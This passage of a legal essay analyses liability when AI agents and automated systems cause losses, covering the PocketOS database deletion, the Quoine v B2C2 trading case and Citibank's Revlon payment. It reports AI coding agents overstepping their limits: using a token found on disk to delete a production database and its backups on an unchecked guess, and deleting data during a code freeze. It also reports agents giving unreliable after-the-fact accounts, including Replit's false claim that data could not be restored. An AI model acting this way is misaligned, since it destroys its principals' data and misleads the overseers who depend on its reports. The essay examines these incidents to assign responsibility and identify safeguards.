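The backups disappeared too. Railway's documentation page *Backups* includes the caveat that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

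Accounts differ on how long the recovery took. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both put the restoration at 30 minutes, while SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* puts it at about an hour. The 30 hours and the 30 minutes can both be right, because the 30 hours run from the deletion and Cooper counts the 30 minutes from when he connected with Crane. Crane says he had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion.

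They also disagree about what happened to the backups. Crane believed Railway kept them on the deleted volume. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" on the customer's screen, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite. He reported that PocketOS had all its data back. Any claim for damages would therefore mostly cover a lost weekend and reconstruction work, not three months of lost bookings.

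### A working key and no instruction to use it

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Nobody had asked the agent to manage domains, let alone delete storage. The token technically allowed the agent to delete the storage, but PocketOS had not delegated that authority to the agent.

When critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", Information Age reported. That is a fair answer to the claim that he authorised the deletion, but not to the claim that he made it possible. A configuration grant can be unintentional, and a working key saved where an agent can read it is such a grant.

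Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token needed to be so powerful. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it has unlimited power, and that customers could not restrict one by operation or environment. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project, and that customers can limit a project token to a single environment, such as staging. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab conceded that the token creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

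The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, tried creating a token and found that its scope depended on where in Railway's menus the user created it. Even a project token, which was limited to one environment, could do anything within that environment. Crane was therefore wrong that tokens could not be limited by environment, but right that they could not be limited by operation. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the database, but it also could not have managed the live service's domains. A token limited to production could have done both. Railway offered finer permissions to outside apps that log in on a user's behalf, but PocketOS was running its own commands.

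The agent made no contract that could bind PocketOS, so the question is whether Railway could treat the agent's command as an instruction from PocketOS. It probably could. A secret token is much better evidence of authority than the company email address in the railcar case, because its purpose is to show that the sender may give commands. Railway did nothing wrong merely by obeying, but it is open to criticism for designing a system in which a token for web addresses could also erase a business's records, with no time to take the command back.

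### The founder's own practices

PocketOS was the principal and the deployer, and it was also a configurer because it created and saved the token. It chose the tools and decided how to back up its data. Many readers of Crane's post thought this was enough to put the blame on PocketOS. Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, quotes a popular reply that called the episode "100% this guy's fault", and judges the reply "not entirely wrong".

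The Daily WTF faults PocketOS for leaving a powerful key unsecured, not reading the documentation for its backups, and relying on one company for both the live data and the copies. It also accuses PocketOS of putting the key in source control, the shared store where programmers keep their code, but the public evidence does not establish this. Crane mentioned only an unrelated file, and Abdelwahab wrote that the key was on the user's machine.

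Crane accepts part of this. "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," he wrote in a reply quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*. But he asked whether a driver who paid for airbags is to blame if they fail to deploy because they do not exist. The comparison fits Cursor's advertised safeguards better than the backups, since Railway clearly documented when the backups would be deleted. Missing safeguards also do not excuse whoever caused the deletion.

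Crane says that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. If so, the company was careless rather than reckless. But negligence includes failing to find out what a reasonable company would have found out, and checking a token's permissions before storing it is a basic precaution.

A reasonable company might also have expected an agent to look for a key. A person fixing a fault in staging would be unlikely to search unrelated files for one, but an agent can search every file on a machine in seconds. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes two earlier deletions. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted an application's production database during a declared freeze on changes. In February 2026, two months before PocketOS lost its database and backups in much the same way, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club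 deleted a production database and its automated backups. The data was recovered a day later from a copy that AWS support held internally.

### Railway's missing delay

Railway decided what its tokens could do, how quickly a deletion took effect and what happened to the backups afterwards, and unlike PocketOS, it knew all three.

The strongest evidence against Railway is the deletion delay in its own dashboard. A customer who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion sent through the API took effect at once. Cooper told Leib that the agent had used an old entry point that lacked the delay. Railway has since added it. Rule 407, which kept Amazon's later peer review from counting as proof of negligence, would do the same for Railway's repair. The rule would not cover the dashboard delay, which existed before the accident and shows that Railway had a workable precaution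 and thought it worth having.

A customer had also raised the backup problem with Railway well before the deletion. In the forum post *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny asked what would happen if they accidentally wiped a production volume and then found the backups gone too. Railway's current guide to Postgres, a widely used database program, is more explicit than the old caveat. It warns that backups do not protect against "deleting the volume itself" and recommends separate copies for that case.

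Crane wanted Railway to demand a typed confirmation or an email before any destructive command. The Daily WTF is sceptical, because cloud providers rarely do this for commands sent by programs, and a valid key normally shows that the sender intends the command. Abdelwahab also pointed out that customers' automatic deployment scripts rely on commands running as soon as they arrive. These are good objections to requiring confirmation, but they are much weaker against delaying the deletion, which lets a script carry on while Railway keeps the data for two more days.

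Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI", but Railway would find it hard to argue that a command from an agent was unforeseeable. Crane notes that on the day before the deletion, Railway had promoted a service for connecting agents to its platform. The promotion did not cause the loss, because the agent did not use that service, which according to Abdelwahab leaves no tokens on the user's disk.

### What Cursor and Anthropic could have prevented

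Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, controlled the software around the model, including its standing instructions and the system for approving commands. In documentation that Crane quotes, Anysphere promised "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production environments. Crane also lists earlier failures. In one, an agent kept running commands that its user had forbidden, and in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged "a critical bug" in a mode meant to restrict what the agent could do. Anysphere therefore knew that its restrictions sometimes failed. The Daily WTF observes that the same list counts against Crane, because he was using a tool with a known record of failures.

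The Daily WTF defends Cursor by pointing to its documentation, which states explicitly that the protection for connected outside services is to ask a person for approval, and that users can turn this off for services they trust. But this agent sent the command with curl, an ordinary program for making web requests, rather than through a connected service. Anysphere's responsibility therefore depends on whether Cursor was set to ask before running such programs, a detail Crane's post does not include. There is a serious case against Anysphere if the approval step was on and failed, but a much weaker one if PocketOS had switched it off.

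Switching it off would not have been unusual. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who disabled approvals because the constant prompts slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials for production databases, and two of their agents deleted tables from live systems. Each was a scratch table that the developer had just created and intended to rebuild, so no production data was lost and the organisation did not treat the deletions as security incidents. On another task, an agent with the same settings and credentials could have deleted production data.

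Anthropic trained the model but had no control over the token, the approval settings or Railway's storage. The complaint against Anthropic is that its model ran into an obstacle, took a token meant for something else and destroyed data on a guess. Anthropic could not call coding an unforeseeable use, since it sells its models for that purpose. It could say that no developer can make a model follow written instructions every time, and that businesses using one must enforce firm limits on what it can do. Crane comes close to agreeing when he calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". To prove negligence, a claimant would probably need Anthropic's test results to show how often the model behaved this way and whether a reasonable developer would have released it. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either Anthropic or Cursor when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's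 entire database gets their data* (2026).

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which examines the deletion as an insurer might, finds that the decisive problem was the lack of any enforceable boundary between the agent and the power to destroy data. That points mainly to PocketOS, which left the key where the agent could reach it, and Railway, which made the key so powerful. The case against Cursor depends on a setting that outsiders cannot see, and the case against Anthropic is the hardest to prove.

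### Contracts between a business and its suppliers

Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Their first job would have been to read the contracts.

Neither Crane's post nor Railway's replies identify the terms PocketOS had accepted, but Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, last updated in January 2026, is an example of such terms. Under that agreement, the customer is responsible for its own backups, and Railway is not meant to be the only place where the customer keeps its data. The customer is also liable for "all uses" of the service that result from the access Railway provides. That wording would cover an agent with a stray token, whether or not the agent counts as one of the customer's authorised users.

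Under one clause that favours the customer, Railway promises commercially reasonable safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use or alteration of customer data. PocketOS could argue that instant deletion broke that promise, but Railway has 30 days after a written complaint to correct the problem or offer a plan. If Railway does neither, the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" is to end the contract. Railway changed its API within days, so a customer on these terms would have won nothing under this clause even if Railway had broken its promise.

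Smaller customers have different terms, but Railway's summary of them lists limits on warranties and caps on damages. A *limitation clause* like this often works in two steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a customer pays $400 a month and a deletion costs the customer $15,000 in staff time and $45,000 in lost profits. The contract excludes lost profits, which removes the $45,000. It then caps everything else at twelve months' fees, so the customer can recover only $4,800 of its $60,000 loss, however careless the supplier was.

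Courts do not enforce every such clause. Under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, a party cannot contract out of responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a case about a child who drowned at a city-run summer camp, the state's Supreme Court held that a signed release generally does not cover gross negligence either, which it described as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary care. Railway published a warning and kept offsite copies that saved the data, so a court would probably find that any negligence by Railway was ordinary.

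### Negligence and defect claims

A business with a poor contract may try to sue in negligence instead. American courts often block such claims under the *economic loss rule*, which keeps purely financial losses out of negligence law. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), the California Supreme Court applied the rule to a homeowner's claim that a bank had mishandled his requests to modify his loans. The court reasoned that the claim would upset the terms of their contract. PocketOS had contracts with Railway and Cursor, so a negligence claim against either would face the same objection.

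The car rental businesses had no contract with Railway, which helps them a little. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor hired by a county took too long to renovate an airport restaurant, and the California Supreme Court let the restaurant's operator sue the contractor for lost profits. But that contractor knew whose restaurant it was renovating, whereas Railway had no comparable dealings with the rental businesses and may never have heard of them. They would do better to claim against PocketOS, subject to any limits in its terms.

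In its classic form, a product defect claim does not require proof of carelessness. PocketOS could argue that a delete command without a delay was a defective design, and point to the dashboard as the safer alternative. But American courts have not settled whether software supplied online is a product, and the economic loss rule applies here too. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court refused to let companies that had chartered oil tankers sue in tort over turbines that had damaged only themselves, which limited the companies to remedies under their contracts. PocketOS would reply that the product destroyed separate property, its database. That is its best argument, though courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

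### The EU's new directive and its limits

Directive 2024/2853, the European Union's revised product liability law, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. Manufacturers must pay for the harm their defective products cause even if they took every care, and no contract can remove that liability towards the injured person. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

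Almost none of this would help in a case like PocketOS's, even for a European company with a newly bought tool. Only natural persons can claim, which rules out PocketOS and any rental business that is a company. A sole trader is a natural person, but the directive covers destroyed data only if the data are "not used for professional purposes". According to its recitals, the explanatory statements at the front, this excludes data used even partly for work. Purely financial loss, such as a Saturday's missed rentals, does not count as damage either. Under the recitals, destroyed data may also involve no material loss if the victim can get them back at no cost, for example from a backup.

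The directive would do far more for a private user. Crane's list of earlier incidents includes someone who asked Cursor to find duplicate articles and watched it delete a dissertation and personal files. If the product was sold after the cut-off date, a European in that position could claim the cost of restoring the personal data without proving carelessness, and a cap in Cursor's terms would not limit the claim. They would still have to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Businesses can still bring any claims they have under national contract and negligence law.

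### Blaming the software, and the agent's "confession"

Crane wrote that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, likewise attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". This may be an accurate description of events, but it fails as a legal defence in California.

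If a rental business sued under California law, AB 316 would deny that defence to PocketOS as a user of the AI system and to Anysphere and Anthropic as developers. Railway is in a different position because it neither built nor used this agent. When it complains about a "rogue customer AI", Railway is in effect blaming PocketOS.

The statute removes one defence but creates no new liability. The claimant must still prove negligence or some other ground for liability, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. PocketOS could therefore argue that nobody could have expected an agent to search for a token, and that Railway should have delayed the deletion. In practice, it may be hard to distinguish "the agent did something no one could foresee" from the defence the statute removes, but a foreseeability defence depends on what the people at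 PocketOS could have known and done.

The best-known evidence is the agent's "confession", which Crane called "the agent on the record, in writing". When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given.

The Daily WTF objects that a language model produces a plausible continuation of the text in front of it. By then that text included the rules, the deletion and an angry question, so an apology listing broken rules was likely whatever had led to the command. Live Science adds that earlier studies found AI agents telling users what they seem to want to hear. The agent also overstated its violation. The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in *git*, a program for tracking changes to code, so deleting a storage volume went against the spirit of the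 rule but not its wording.

Replit's agent shows how unreliable such statements can be. After it deleted the database in 2025, it called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had panicked, according to Fortune (2025). It also told the user that the data could not be restored, but Replit's ordinary rollback restored it.

The confession has some value because it points to facts that an investigator can check elsewhere, such as which rules were in force and whether anyone had asked for a deletion. But it would be odd evidence to use against Cursor. American evidence rules let a court treat what employees or agents say about their work as their employer's own admission. Software is not an agent in that sense. Even if it were, a court could treat the confession as PocketOS's admission, not Cursor's, because the software was working for PocketOS.

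An investigator looking for the cause would want the log of what the agent read and wrote before it sent the command, and could then run the same model repeatedly from the same starting point. If it deleted the volume in most runs with approvals switched on, that would be evidence against Cursor and Anthropic. If the deletions stopped when the stray token was removed, that would confirm how much depended on the token. Crane's post includes the command and the confession, but not the earlier log or Cursor's approval settings.

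## Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts when programs trade by mistake

The Amazon and PocketOS agents deleted things but made no contracts with outsiders. In April 2017, programs on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange traded at about 250 times the market price, and nobody noticed until the next morning. None of the programs was an AI agent, but the dispute is relevant because the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) when a contract made by programs fails because of a mistake. A party that enters a contract by mistake normally has to honour it unless the other side knew, or at least should have known, of the mistake. When programs do the trading, a court first has to decide whose knowledge to examine.

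### A password change and a fallback price

Quoine ran an exchange where customers could trade one cryptocurrency for another. It was also the exchange's main *market-maker*, a trader that continuously offers to buy and sell so that customers always have someone to trade with. Its pricing program set these offers using prices from other exchanges.

On 13 April, Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems for security reasons and forgot to update the pricing program. The program could no longer read outside prices, so it stopped making offers. An alert should have gone out, but its notification setting was off, according to the Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). Over the next six days, customers gradually used up the existing offers to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, for bitcoin.

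The shortage then set off a second automatic process. Two customers, the firm Pulsar and the trader Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software used the available offers to constantly estimate what it would cost them to buy the ether back. With so few offers left, the software flagged both customers as being at risk of default and began buying ether on their behalf at the best available price.

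B2C2, an English trading company, also had a program on the exchange. The program based its prices on the 20 best offers it could see and would have stopped working if there were none. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote it, therefore gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Boonen told the trial court that the fallback had to be a price B2C2 would not regret if somebody accepted it.

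Quoine's software bought the cheapest ether first, at about 0.04 bitcoin. It then accepted other traders' offers at prices from 0.05 to 1 bitcoin. Shortly before midnight GMT it reached B2C2's offers at 10 bitcoin. With bitcoin at roughly $1,200, the cost of 10 ether rose as follows:

| | At the market price | At B2C2's price |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bitcoin per ether | 0.04 | 10 |
| Cost in bitcoin | 0.4 | 100 |
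| Cost in dollars | $480 | $120,000 |

In all, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin, when the market price would have been about 12.4 bitcoin. Pulsar had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the software did not check for sufficient funds, so it took more than 3,000 and left the account overdrawn.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine relied on a risk statement on its website, which said Quoine could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". It had posted the statement without telling customers that their terms had changed, and the courts held that the statement was not part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining argument was that the trades were invalid because Pulsar and Tomita had made a mistake.

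### The majority's route to the programmer

Singapore law has two rules for contracts made when only one party is mistaken. Under the common law, there is no contract if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it, which includes deliberately ignoring the obvious. Under equity, a more flexible set of rules that judges developed to soften the common law, a court may cancel the contract if the other party only ought to have known of the mistake, provided that party also behaved unconscionably. In 2005, the court applied the common law rule to buyers who ordered laser printers in bulk from a website that listed them at S$66 instead of S$3,854. It held that there was no contract because the buyers knew the price was wrong.

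Those buyers were people looking at a screen. As far as the judges knew, nobody had raised this defence before for trades between algorithms. Four of the five judges found for B2C2, and their reasoning can be set out in six steps.

1. Two programs can make a contract even though no human knows about it at the time. A driver who puts money into a car park's ticket machine makes a contract with the owner in much the same way.
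2. These programs were *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. They did only what their programmers had set them to do.
3. The parties themselves knew nothing of the trades as they happened. A court looking for knowledge therefore has to work back from the program's output to the programmer.
4. The relevant period runs from the programming up to the moment of the contract. Someone who discovers a mistake later and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot plead ignorance.
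5. The programmer need not have foreseen the particular mistake. It is enough if he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and he acted to take advantage of that.
6. Boonen neither knew this nor wrote the program for that purpose, so the contracts stood.

The sixth step rested on the trial judge's findings. Boonen had chosen the fallback mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price unlikely, had not considered customers who traded with borrowed money, and learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades. The majority said he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

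Quoine had proposed a different test, in which the court would imagine the parties meeting on the floor of an exchange just before the trade, with the market information then available. The majority called this "wholly artificial" because the parties had chosen to let programs trade for them and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

The majority had another reason to reject the common law defence. Nobody had made a mistake about a *term* of the contract. Both programs had worked as designed, and the price was the one B2C2's program had offered. Pulsar and Tomita were wrong only in assuming that the exchange would work properly. The judges relied on *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats after seeing a sample, then refused them because they were new and he had wanted old. A buyer who wrongly believes the oats are old is still bound by the sale,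 even if the seller knows of that belief, unless the seller also knows the buyer thinks the contract promises old oats.

The fifth step is very hard for a claimant to satisfy. Boonen said the fallback was meant for moments "when the unfathomable actually crystallises". He had not worked out what those moments might be, so he could not have known that every acceptance would be a blunder. This approach makes a programmer who never asks why anyone would accept an absurd price safer than one who does. Equity's "ought to have known" standard reduces this advantage only slightly, because the claimant must also prove unconscionable conduct.

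The outcome for Quoine was less harsh than the test suggests. Quoine had configured its system carelessly, and the judgment left it liable to B2C2. But the trial judge refused to make it hand over the bitcoin, because the price had risen so much since 2017, and left the amount of damages for a later hearing. The majority's rule did not depend on Quoine's carelessness, however, and would have protected B2C2 equally if a hacker had cut off the price feed.

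### Lord Mance's reasonable trader

Lord Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He agreed that there was no mistake about a term, so Quoine could not rely on the common law. But he thought a court could use equity to cancel a contract for any sufficiently fundamental mistake, and that the majority was examining Boonen's state of mind at the wrong time. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market.

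Lord Mance thought there was only one possible answer, and B2C2 had given it at 6.15 the next morning, when it emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Boonen testified that he had wondered whether something incredible had happened in the market overnight. Lord Mance replied that B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so the thought could not have lasted more than a second.

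The majority thought the email helped B2C2, because Boonen would not have reported a breakdown if he had planned to exploit a mistake. That is a good answer to the charge that he had planned to, but it does not answer Lord Mance's point that B2C2 should not keep a windfall it had recognised at once as the result of an error. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

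His test is easy to apply to a trade at 250 times the market price, but harder to apply at prices closer to the market rate. Quoine's software also accepted other traders' offers that night, some at 0.05 bitcoin, only a quarter above the market rate, and one at 25 times the rate. A reasonable trader might attribute the 0.05 bitcoin offers to a thin market and the offer at 25 times the rate to a fault, but would have to guess at some prices in between.

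A program can resell what it has bought long before anyone notices a mistake, which can make the trades harder to undo. Lord Mance would have granted relief because cancelling the trades harmed nobody else and B2C2 had not shown that it would suffer. But B2C2's program had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine acted. Neither side relied on those sales in the argument about mistake, though similar sales might decide another case.

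### When nobody wrote the output

The majority limited its rule to deterministic programs, and agents built on language models usually aren't deterministic. The model picks each piece of its output from a range of likely continuations, so the same request can lead to different purchases. A developer can remove most of that randomness, which would bring the agent close to the court's definition. Even then, nobody would have chosen its prices or quantities in advance, whereas Boonen had typed in the number 10 and a court could ask him why. The majority's rule depends more on a person having made that kind of choice than on the program being deterministic.

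Suppose a supplier's website lists drums of varnish at $9 instead of $900, and a furniture maker's agent orders 50 of them overnight. The engineers who trained the model have never heard of the supplier, the firm that built the agent wrote no rule about varnish, and everyone at the workshop was asleep. If a court looks for a programmer who knew of the mistake, it will find nobody, and the supplier will have to deliver $45,000 worth of varnish for $450. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, whom the majority quoted, had warned that the law of mistake might never apply to people who contract by algorithm, because they are unaware of each contract as it forms. The majority replied that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake. That test works for a fallback price that a programmer set for a reason, but much less well for the varnish order, because no person decided to place it.

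A court could keep most of the majority's approach but consider the deployer's knowledge instead of the programmer's. The judgment would allow this, since its fourth step covers the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's. The trial judge had also reasoned that with a simple machine such as a kitchen blender, the relevant knowledge is that of the person who puts in the ingredients. He looked to the programmer because trading software acts long after anyone has switched it on. He expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

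The deployer chooses the agent's task, receives the benefit and can watch what it does. If the furniture maker had told its agent to look for pricing errors and order before the seller noticed, its knowledge would be easy to prove. A test based on the deployer's knowledge works badly against a deployer who gives a bland instruction and never looks at the orders, because that deployer profits from not knowing.

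An AI agent may leave evidence that B2C2's program could not. Before ordering, it might write in its log that $9 is probably a typing error and that it should act quickly. If a human buyer had thought this, the law would generally treat the buyer's employer as knowing it too. Software is not an agent in that legal sense, and a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acted. Still, a note written before the order is better evidence than an apology written afterwards, like the PocketOS agent's. A deployer could also set up a check for such notes.

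Under Lord Mance's approach, a court would ask how the deal looked to a reasonable person in the trade, so it would not need to decide whose knowledge counts. Contract law already interprets the parties' words this way. The deployer would gain nothing by staying ignorant of what its agent did, and the supplier would not need access to the agent's log. The objection is that buyers and sellers need to know whether a deal will bind them. A drum of varnish priced at $9 is plainly an error, but one at $600 might be a clearance sale, and judges who know how a deal turned out may think the error was more obvious than it was.

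For AI agents, the appearance of the deal seems the better starting point because often no human will have known anything at the time. The deployer's actual knowledge would be an additional ground. The case for this approach is weaker on financial exchanges, where traders depend on completed trades being final. Exchanges can also write their own rules for bad trades, and Quoine's chief technology officer listed several that had done so, including Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange.

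The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model statutes for countries to adopt, considered settling the question in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. One suggestion was to infer a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the party deployed it. The guide to the law (UNCITRAL, 2025) explains that the commission decided against such a rule and left judges to identify what matters in each case.

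### An order for 100 instead of one

Legislatures have dealt more directly with the simpler question of whether an automated order counts as the buyer's own. Suppose the furniture maker's owner tells the agent to buy one belt sander for $400. The agent misreads "100 mm" in the product's name as a quantity and orders 100 sanders for $40,000. The seller's software confirms the order within a second.

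In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, "electronic agents", programs that someone uses to act without human review, can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The furniture maker therefore cannot escape the order merely because nobody there saw it.

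Section 10 of the same Act gives relief for some errors. A buyer and seller might agree on a security procedure, such as a message repeating the quantity back for confirmation. If only the buyer follows it, the buyer can avoid the effect of an error that the seller would have caught by following it too.

The section also protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with the other side's program. If the owner had personally typed 100 on the seller's website, and the site had offered no chance to prevent or correct the error, the owner could cancel. To do so, the owner would have to tell the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return the sanders, and not use them. The seller cannot remove this right by contract. But in this example the error arose in the buyer's own software, so the right probably does not apply. That would leave someone who delegates a purchase to an agent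 with less protection than someone who mistypes an order.

Section 10 leaves other errors to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake. American courts can generally cancel a contract for one side's serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of it, or if enforcement would be unconscionable. A seller that has supplied this four-person workshop with one tool at a time for years has reason to suspect an order for 100 sanders, but a wholesaler that ships hundreds a day does not. Even the first seller can argue that the workshop took the risk of a wrong quantity by letting a language model place unchecked orders, and courts will not cancel a contract for a party that bore the risk.

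The UNCITRAL Model Law has no force until a legislature enacts it, but it was written with AI in mind and expressly covers systems that are not deterministic. Article 7 attributes an automated action according to any procedure the parties have agreed. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result alone does not prevent this, so Article 7 attributes the order for 100 sanders to the furniture maker. UNCITRAL stresses that attribution identifies the person behind the output but does not settle who is liable, so the furniture maker could still rely on its country's law of mistake.

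Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives the buyer another defence. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the seller cannot rely on the order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected the action and the seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the buyer did not expect it. The workshop's regular supplier probably meets the second condition and the wholesaler probably does not, much as under American law.

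The first condition may be harder for the furniture maker. If agents of this type are known to confuse measurements with quantities, the seller will argue that a reasonable buyer would have expected such an error eventually. The furniture maker can answer that it expected occasional errors but not an order for 100 sanders. If a court accepted the seller's argument, buyers would have the least protection against the best-known faults, though they would also have more reason to set a quantity limit.

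Article 8 is closer to Lord Mance's view than to the majority's, because its test of what a party "could reasonably be expected to have known" does not depend on what a programmer was thinking. If Article 8 had applied in 2017, Quoine could have argued that its customers did not expect to pay 250 times the market price and that B2C2 should have realised this. B2C2 would have answered that the word "irreversible" in Quoine's terms was an agreement to the contrary.

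Businesses can settle much of this in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a set of standard clauses that builds on the Model Law. It is still being drafted for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved it. The furniture maker's contract could simply require the seller to hold any order for more than ten of the same tool until a named person confirmed the quantity. If the seller shipped 100 sanders without waiting, the furniture maker could refuse them under the contract without having to prove what anyone knew.

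## Citibank's mistaken Revlon payment: what an approval is worth

Nobody reviewed the trades in the *Quoine* case before the programs made them. An obvious precaution is to have a person approve each important action. On 11 August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a payment that should have sent $7.8 million in interest to a group of lenders. The bank sent the interest and, by mistake, $894 million of its own money. The payment software had no AI in it, but the case is useful here because the court's findings describe what each approver saw and believed. Judge Jesse Furman made those findings after a trial in December 2020, and the federal appeal decision, the Second Circuit's *In re Citibank* (2022), repeats them almost word for word.

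### Three approvals and one mistaken belief

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan that lenders had made to the cosmetics company Revlon in 2016. It collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. Revlon did not have to repay the principal until September 2023. In August 2020, five of the lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a newer one, so Revlon owed them interest up to the day of the exchange. For administrative convenience, Revlon decided to pay every lender its interest at the same time, but no principal was supposed to leave the bank.

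In Citibank's payment program, Flexcube, the easiest way to pay the interest, and perhaps the only way, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. By default, Flexcube would then wire out the principal as well, so staff had to redirect it to an internal "wash account". Citibank's manual required them to enter that account in three fields, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. All three approvers believed that filling in PRINCIPAL alone was enough.

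Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" approval, because three people had to look at each transaction. Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi, who worked for the contractor Wipro, entered the payment between 5.15 and 5.45 p.m. and filled in only the PRINCIPAL field. Arokia Raj, a Wipro team manager, checked it and found nothing wrong. Raj then emailed Vincent Fratta, a senior manager at Citibank in Delaware, noting that the principal was set to wash. Fratta replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

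When Raj went to release the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning: "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank." It gave no amount. Raj knew the interest was supposed to leave the bank, so he clicked "YES" to continue.

Less than an hour later, Ravi sent Raj the supporting documents, including screenshots that listed $894 million under "Amount Paid". Ravi noticed nothing wrong because he had assumed that Flexcube had paid this sum into the wash account. Raj found the error the next morning during a routine comparison of the bank's incoming and outgoing money. Fratta at first warned colleagues that "Flexcube is not working properly", but learned during the day that it had followed the settings they had given it.

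### How the lenders nearly kept $500 million

Citibank began asking for the principal back that afternoon. Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned $385 million, but ten managers acting for another 126 lenders refused to return roughly $500 million. Investors doubted that Revlon could repay the loan, which was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. A lender with a $1 million share, worth perhaps $250,000 on the market, had just received the full $1 million.

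In New York, someone who receives money by mistake must generally return it, unless they have changed their position so much that repayment would be unjust. The payer can recover the money "however negligent" the payer was, in the words of an 1873 decision that the Second Circuit quotes, so Citibank's carelessness did not defeat its claim.

The managers relied on an exception called *discharge for value*. It lets a creditor keep a third party's mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor made no misrepresentation and had no notice of the mistake. New York's highest court had adopted it in *Banque Worms v. BankAmerica* (1991). Spedley, a company that owed Banque Worms nearly $2 million, told its bank to pay and then withdrew the instruction, but the bank paid anyway. The court let Banque Worms keep the money because it wanted creditors to be able to treat a wire transfer as final.

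Furman ruled for the managers in February 2021. Each lender had received exactly what Revlon owed it. Furman thought it reasonable to believe that one of the world's most sophisticated banks had meant to send the money.

The appeal court disagreed. Spedley's debt had been due and Banque Worms had demanded payment, whereas Revlon had three more years to repay, so its lenders were not yet entitled to the money.

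The court also held that the managers had notice of the mistake, because they knew enough to make a prudent investor suspicious. Citibank had given no advance warning of an early repayment, although the loan agreement required it. The lenders' lawsuit, filed the day after the payment, alleged that Revlon was insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion. Revlon could have bought back much of the loan far more cheaply on the market. Four days before the payment, it had made an elaborate offer to other creditors to avoid repaying this loan early. A telephone call to Citibank would have revealed the mistake, but none of the ten managers called.

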